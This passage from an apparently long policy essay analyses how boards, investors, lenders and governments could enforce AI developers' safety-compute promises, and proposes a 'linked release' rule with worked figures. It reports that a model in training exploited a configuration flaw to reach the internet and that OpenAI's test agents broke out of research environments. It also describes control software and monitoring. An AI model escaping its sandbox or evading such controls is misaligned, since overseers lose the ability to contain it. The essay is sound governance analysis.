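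Lenders may have more influence later. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to borrow at some point (The Korea Times). Loan contracts often contain covenants, promises the borrower must keep until it repays the debt, and a covenant could set a minimum for safety compute. Unlike a shareholder, the lender would keep its leverage after handing over the money. But it would have little reason to demand early repayment from a borrower that paid on time and fell short only on safety compute. It would be more likely to charge a fee and waive the breach.

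### Governments

A legislature does not appropriate a private company's money, so it cannot freeze a developer's budget as it can an agency's. It can withhold only what the government provides, which is small compared with a developer's revenue. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That maximum equals about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone, which was $16.96 billion.

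The government tried this kind of pressure in February 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic went to court instead of giving way, and its revenue was 47 per cent higher in the third quarter than in the second. The dispute also shows a risk in relying on government procurement to promote safety, because the government used it here against limits that the developer had set for itself.

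OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* proposes a procurement gate, a test that developers would have to pass before selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate and the third-party audits depend on earlier steps that the blueprint does not spell out. If banks and hospitals copied the government's test, a developer that failed it might lose much more than federal sales.

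The government has even less to withhold through grants and public computing centres. In 2023, a federal task force proposed a national computing resource for AI researchers that would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months are about 160 times that annual cost, so losing access would hardly affect a developer. The money would do more good if it went to outside safety researchers, who lack chips, and funding them would not require threatening anyone.

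The federal government has used conditional money in AI policy, but the condition applied to states. In December 2025, Trump's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* directed the Commerce Department to identify states with "onerous" AI laws. Those states would lose non-deployment funds from a $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband. These funds are roughly what a state has left after paying to build the network. Earlier that year, senators considered tying new broadband money to a pause on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the pause.

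The order resembles a conditional appropriation, since the department judges which state laws are onerous and a state can protect its money by not having any. States rely on federal grants, so the condition can be a real threat. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to withhold 5 per cent of highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Congress wrote that condition into law, but the broadband condition came from the president and applies only as far as federal law allows.

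The order does not bind developers, however the courts rule on it. An AI company loses nothing when Colorado or California loses broadband money, and it may gain if the state repeals a law it would have had to obey. To put similar pressure on developers, the government would have to withhold something they cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a permit for a data centre or a connection to the power grid.

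A legislature can also impose duties directly. It could set a ceiling on capability compute or a minimum for safety compute, require developers to open their records, and let a court order compliance. A developer's wealth would not help it ignore such an order. Existing US laws do much less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on infrastructure and computing power in the third quarter of 2026, or $1 million about every half hour, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). A fine of that size for missing a safety minimum would therefore cost far less than meeting the minimum.

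Lack of political will is the larger obstacle in Washington. Trump has argued that AI regulation would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, according to The National. A future Congress could still choose to regulate, but it would face the same argument each time an order to stop training took effect.

State attorneys general have come closest to using a hold on an AI developer. OpenAI wanted to restructure and risked losing half of SoftBank's $40 billion if it failed, and the attorneys general could have gone to court to block the plan. They used that position to obtain 20 concessions, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a critic of the plan that still called the result a substantial improvement. In terms of the compliance condition, *V* was large and the threat of refusal was credible.

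But the attorneys general could use that consent as leverage only once. After the restructuring, they faced the last-tranche problem, with little left to withhold. If they had wanted a quarterly minimum for safety compute, the time to ask was before they consented. California kept some rights, including 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control and quarterly meetings with senior managers, and a San Francisco court can settle disputes over the memorandum. None of the memorandum's 28 clauses sets an amount for safety research.

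### Chips that the developer must pay for anyway

Long-term contracts limit what all of these parties can do, because withholding chips does not cancel the bill for them. Anthropic's amended prospectus puts its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz quotes a report on the first version that listed contracts of $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, payable "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic had agreed to pay two smaller suppliers, Nscale and Lambda, up to $86 billion to rent Nvidia chips into the 2030s. It could not cancel most of its cloud agreements.

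These contracts have already settled much of next year's spending. Anthropic's third-quarter bill was about $5 billion, a rate of $20 billion a year, but $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because commitments can include hardware that a company pays for up front and uses for years. Still, anyone who controls the budget but first reviews it next summer will find that most of the money is already owed.

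A board that wanted to limit total compute would therefore have to act before the company signed the contract, which is when the IMF advises governments to control spending. It could require its consent for any compute contract above $1 billion and ask how much of the capacity would go to safety. Neither the OpenAI Foundation's list of reserved decisions nor the Trust's power to elect directors includes a vote on such a contract, so both bodies would depend on the board to raise it. Investors would have to set the condition in their own agreements before the developer signed with its suppliers.

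Once Anthropic has signed a contract for chips, whoever controls the money can still control how the chips are used. Anthropic could use chips withheld from training to serve customers or give them to safety researchers, and whoever controls the money could reasonably insist on the latter. Restricting use is therefore more practical than withholding payment, provided someone checks that the chips are not returned to training.

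The contracts also give managers a strong argument against withholding money or compute. Anthropic's commitments exceed the roughly $237 billion in its accounts by more than $650 billion, which it has to raise from future revenue, new shares or loans. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems can improve their successors. If someone who controls the money delays that work, managers will argue that the company might then be unable to pay its suppliers. Navy officials put Congress in a similar position in 1905 by spending a year's money in six months, although Anthropic's managers broke no rule by signing the contracts.

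The table compares the candidates with a parliament.

| Purse-holder | Legal power to stop spending | Information | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, over an agency | Yes, since officials may spend only what it has voted | Its own auditors, who often report late | It stays in office, but the public may lose a service |
| A developer's board | Yes, if it reserves the decision | Mostly managers' reports, plus an outside auditor under the accord | Staff and investors may side with managers, as at OpenAI in 2023 |
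| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | It can halt releases and replace directors; its power over compute is unclear | The committee's chair sees what the company's directors see | Most Foundation directors would be opposing their own decision |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Only through the four directors it elects | Probably what those directors pass on | The founders and employees together may be able to overrule it |
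| Anthropic's founders | Yes, in practice | Full access | They keep control, but they are also the spenders |
| Investors | Only over money they have not yet paid | Whatever their contracts provide | Other investors can replace them, and suppliers may lose sales |
| Governments | Over small sums now, and over training itself if they pass a law | They can require records by law | They stay in office but face claims that they have helped China |

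## A release rule that ties training compute to verified safety spending

Managers will regret neglecting safety research only if whoever controls the budget withholds compute they want, which is usually compute for training. No outsider seems to have withheld training compute to enforce a spending promise yet, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their own training until they were satisfied with their safeguards.

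### Training that developers held back themselves

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

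OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. RL is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Smaller runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

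OpenAI wanted "more evidence of alignment" before the large run went ahead, but it did not say how much would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Meanwhile, many other jobs had to wait until OpenAI moved them into more secure environments. It moved safety and alignment jobs first, so capability work waited for safety work, but only in the order of these moves.

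The next pause began on 20 September, after a model in training exploited a configuration flaw and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that some escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults and resumed training on 1 October, but disclosed this only on 23 October.

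Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nothing suggests that OpenAI needed their approval to resume training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November the company was training frontier models without live internet access and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

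Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to The Indian Express (2026), which read the company's prospectus. Anthropic said the delay lasted six weeks and was decided independently of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

| Training held back | Who decided | Condition for going ahead | Who checked |
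|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's largest RL run, until 28 August | OpenAI | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI; it named no outside checker |
| OpenAI's most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Repairs after its agents tried to break out | OpenAI; METR and Redwood had not verified fixes from their own review |
| Anthropic's new model, about six weeks | Anthropic | Better protection against theft | Anthropic, as far as outsiders know |

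These pauses show that a developer can delay expensive training for weeks while continuing the rest of its business. They are poor evidence that an outsider could force unwilling managers to do the same. The conditions also concerned safeguards, not spending, so either company could have met them while giving its alignment researchers very little compute.

### Safety cases before training continues

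On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal condition, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier RL run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

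卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, published in the Chinese financial press, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. Once the training team has written its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the team must answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. The Safety and Security Committee can read the documents, and auditors must have enough access to check them.

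Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder for an enthusiastic majority to push a run through, but the reviewers are all executives of the company that wants the model. On this account, the committee sees the case but doesn't have to approve it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it may struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover only RL training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks that fully implementing them would be an enormous improvement.

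In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, software that can enforce a condition of this kind. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each researcher's job receives an identity number, and the software checks whether the job still has permission each time it needs output from a model. Research jobs that use AI agents must be linked to an approved safety case. If someone orders a job to stop, it stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission.

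### Anthropic's weaker pledge

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it retreated from that promise in February 2026. It argued that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue development, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that, under the revised policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

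The earlier promise depended on the state of Anthropic's own safeguards, and the revised one also depends on its competitors. If two developers with equally dangerous models both follow the revised policy, neither has a lead, so neither has to pause, however poor their safeguards are. A developer that is behind never has to pause either. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did for six weeks, but its policy no longer requires it to in a close race.

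Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for drastic action on AI, and its reviewers share many of its concerns, but Anthropic's revision is consistent with their finding.

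### How a linked release would work

A linked release is a rule that releases capability compute only in step with verified safety compute. The example here uses invented numbers.

Take a developer that has 1,000 units of R&D compute a quarter and has promised 200 of them to safety. Of the 800 capability units, it can use 480 freely, and a purse-holder holds back the other 320. After each quarter, an auditor works out how much compute safety research really received. The developer then gets the same proportion of the 320 units for the next quarter:

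units released = 320 × verified safety units ÷ 200

The purse-holder never releases more than 320 units, so a lab that does more safety work than it promised gets no extra training compute. If the auditor verifies 60 safety units, or 30 per cent of the promise, the purse-holder releases 96 units and withholds 224.

| Verified safety units this quarter | Released next quarter | Withheld | Capability ceiling next quarter |
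|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 320 | 480 |
| 60 | 96 | 224 | 576 |
| 100 | 160 | 160 | 640 |
| 150 | 240 | 80 | 720 |
| 200 | 320 | 0 | 800 |

Managers who give safety only 60 units gain 140 for training in the first quarter and lose 224 in the next. If they do this every quarter, they get 716 capability units a quarter (480 + 96 + 140) instead of the 800 they would get by keeping their promise. A freeze on safety compute would not have reduced their capability units.

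This calculation assumes that the auditor always finds the shortfall and the purse-holder always acts on it. If the chance of detection is 0.8 and the chance of refusal is 0.9, the managers expect to lose 0.8 × 0.9 × 224, or about 161 units, which is still more than the 140 they gain. If the chance of refusal falls to 0.5, they expect to lose about 90 units and do better by breaking the promise. The rule deters them only if the product of the two chances exceeds 0.625.

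A larger hold would work with weaker enforcement. If the purse-holder held back all 800 capability units, the product would only have to exceed 0.25. But an honest developer would lose more from the auditor's mistakes. If the auditor wrongly rejected 60 units of genuine safety work, the developer would lose 96 units under a hold of 320 and 240 under a hold of 800. A hold of 200 would be too small, because even with perfect enforcement it would take back only what the managers had gained. A hold of 320 is a compromise between these risks.

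### What to do with the withheld chips

The developer usually has to pay for the 224 held units anyway, so managers would probably like to use them to serve customers. If they valued that use half as much as training, they would lose the equivalent of 112 units from the hold, less than the 140 they had gained by neglecting safety. The rule therefore has to forbid using held units to serve customers.

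The table shows three other uses, assuming that the developer keeps its safety promise in the quarter when it loses the 224 units.

| Use of the 224 units | Capability | Developer's safety team | Outside researchers | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them idle | 576 | 200 | 0 | 224 |
| Give them to the safety team | 576 | 424 | 0 | 0 |
| Give them to outside researchers | 576 | 200 | 224 | 0 |

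Leaving chips idle is the easiest option to check, since an auditor can see whether machines are running. But at Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, leaving 224 of 1,000 units idle would cost about $660 million a quarter and produce no safety research, so managers would have a strong case for ending the hold early.

Giving the chips to the safety team directs them to the people who had too few. But the team would jump from 60 units to 424, about seven times as much, which would cause the problems of a year-end rush. The transferred units also should not count towards the next review. If they did, the 224 units plus the usual 60 would come to 284, and the developer would earn a full release without choosing to give its team any extra chips.

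Outside researchers do not answer to the developer's managers, so the managers would lose all 224 units. The researchers would need projects ready to start, and a purse-holder could keep a list of approved ones. Some would also need access to the developer's models, which it may refuse for security reasons. If cloud contracts stop the developer from passing on its capacity, it could pay the researchers the equivalent in cash.

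The best arrangement is probably a mixture that gives the safety team first claim on up to 140 units, the amount it was owed. Outside researchers would receive the other 84 and any of the 140 that the team could not use.

### The terms of the hold

The rule should hold back a share of R&D compute, in this case 32 per cent, and fix the safety promise at 20 per cent, so that both amounts grow with the developer. Release follows an audit of the developer's job logs that shows how much compute safety research used. The auditor judges the result and reports directly to the purse-holder, not through managers. The purse-holder must then apply the formula, so it cannot use the hold to demand something the developer never promised.

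The default follows the 1982 construction law. The chips stay on hold until the developer has filed complete records, and if the auditor does not object within two weeks, the developer's own figure stands.

Quarterly reviews would be simple, but managers could cut safety compute on the first day of a quarter and keep the full release until the end. Dean and Larsen's fortnightly reports would let the purse-holder reset the release every two weeks, using the average of the latest six reports. If safety compute fell from 200 units to 60, the developer would lose about 37 units of training compute after the first low report and the full 224 after the sixth. Averaging also means that one fortnight of high safety compute would not earn a full release, and a safety team could use little compute while preparing a large experiment without a sharp cut in the release.

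The purse-holder also needs an emergency exception. For example, criminals might be exploiting a flaw in a released model that only a large training run can fix. The purse-holder and the auditor could jointly release up to 50 extra units for two weeks, to be used only for that run. The developer would publish the decision within a month and give up the same number of units later. A rival's new model would not count as an emergency, because developers could then claim the exception every few weeks.

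A developer may also stop its own training for safety reasons. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluations in September, so some of its safety experiments presumably stopped too. Counting this pause as neglect under a linked release would penalize the company for its caution. The auditor should therefore leave out any fortnight in which the developer stopped both capability work and the safety work that depends on the same models.

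In the last quarter of the agreement, managers could take 140 units from safety without risking a later release, because none would remain. To deter this, the developer would pay a deposit to an independent trustee at the start. The deposit would equal the cost of 320 units for one quarter, or about $950 million for a developer with Anthropic's bill. After the final audit, the trustee would return the deposit in proportion to verified safety compute and give the rest to outside researchers. Neither the purse-holder nor the auditor should receive any of the forfeited money, since both would then gain if the audit found a shortfall.

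### If rivals keep training

Anthropic's argument about rivals is much weaker against a linked release than against a pause. A developer that keeps its promise gets all 800 capability units and never has to stop. A rival that broke the same promise would have 940, so the honest developer would have about 15 per cent less. This handicap comes from the safety promise itself, so a developer that cannot accept it should promise less safety spending.

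Going first may also help. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* quotes Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI safety institute, as arguing that each developer has "a unilateral slowdown button that slows down all the other labs". This could happen if developers hurry partly because they fear falling behind. But a rival might instead speed up to take the lead, and Irving's remark is not evidence of which response is more likely.

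A rule shared across developers would answer the objection better. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow AI progress. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say that no company can credibly slow down alone, and that developers want a neutral party to hold them all to the same rules. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed shared safety thresholds so that cautious developers would not lose ground. A standards body could apply the same safety share and the same hold to every member. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form such a body by early 2027, but it could not bind a developer that refused to join.

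Legislatures rarely face this problem, since an agency like the IRS has no competitor that collects taxes faster. Defence spending is an exception, because a ministry can claim that any delay will help a foreign enemy.

### Useless work and unsafe models

Managers could use all 200 units on experiments that teach nobody anything, but this would free no chips for training, because the units have to go to safety either way. The temptation to run useless experiments comes mainly from staffing, since managers may want the people who design good experiments to work on a product instead. The agreement therefore also needs to set a minimum number of safety researchers.

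OpenAI's dissenting report would be useful here too. An outside researcher could pick several safety projects each quarter and argue that they were not worth their compute. The auditor would then exclude any project whose team had no good answer. This would give the auditor more discretion and lead to disputes, a difficulty Congress also had with the IRS's plans. The auditor should therefore exclude only projects that are plainly worthless.

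A developer could also do 200 units of excellent research and still be unable to control its next model. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, argues that AI companies need a more careful culture, not only new rules, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A linked release does not show whether a particular run is safe, just as a parliament's vote to fund research on patient safety does not guarantee safer hospitals. The purse-holder should therefore require an approved safety case for the run as well as the promised spending. Reviewers would judge whether the developer could control this model, while the promised spending would fund research that later safety cases will need.

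Spending on safeguards can also grow without any new research. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses compute equal to about 20 per cent of the inference compute (the compute models use to produce output) that it monitors. OpenAI did not disclose how much of its total compute the monitoring covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If a developer monitored 500 units of inference, the monitoring would use 100 units, half of the 200 it had promised for research. Monitoring may be well worth doing, but it should have its own line in the accounts and not count towards the research promise.

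### Reviews that come too late

A developer might finish training a model before an auditor has checked the last quarter's logs, but the purse-holder can enforce a ceiling it has already set without a new audit. Software like Control Room could block any job that would take capability work above 576 units. Control Room checks requests for a model's output, so the initial stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text, would probably need a similar check in the software that assigns chips to jobs.

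Even with quick enforcement, managers would have time to relabel capability work as safety work before an audit caught them. With fortnightly resets, managers would start losing chips within weeks. Legislatures' auditors usually take much longer, as GAO did with the patient safety agency.

Even with faster reviews, efficiency gains would let the same 576 units produce more capability each year. A linked release can keep safety research in proportion to capability research, but the purse-holder would also have to lower the ceiling over time to limit capability itself.

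### When the board wants a waiver

A board that ties the release of training compute to verified safety spending could vote to suspend that rule just before an important training run. Developers have already given themselves similar flexibility. According to AiNews, OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic changed its pledge before anyone outside the company could enforce the original.

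The formula makes a waiver somewhat less tempting. If safety research receives 190 of its 200 units, the developer loses only 16 capability units, whereas an all-or-nothing rule would withhold all 320 and almost force the board to intervene. The hold also continues by default, so directors don't have to act to enforce it. But a board determined to recover the chips can still waive the rule.

A stronger option is for the developer to sign a contract that gives outside researchers an enforceable right to their share of the withheld compute. The board could then no longer cancel the hold by itself, because the researchers could sue. But a university due 84 units might still accept 40 immediately and drop its claim. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, banks find it harder to rescue a bad project when they have to share the cost. Dividing the claim among several universities could similarly make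 it harder for the developer to settle with all of them.

Parliaments are at least as likely as developers to waive a funding condition under pressure. In the nineteenth century, Congress covered coercive deficiencies, in which agencies overspent their appropriations and left it to pay the difference, and the World Bank kept paying governments that broke their loan conditions. A parliament can also change its own law, and outsiders usually have no contract they could use to stop it. A developer could therefore bind itself more firmly than a parliament can by signing away its power to waive the release rule, but its board would have to agree before knowing which training run it will want to save.
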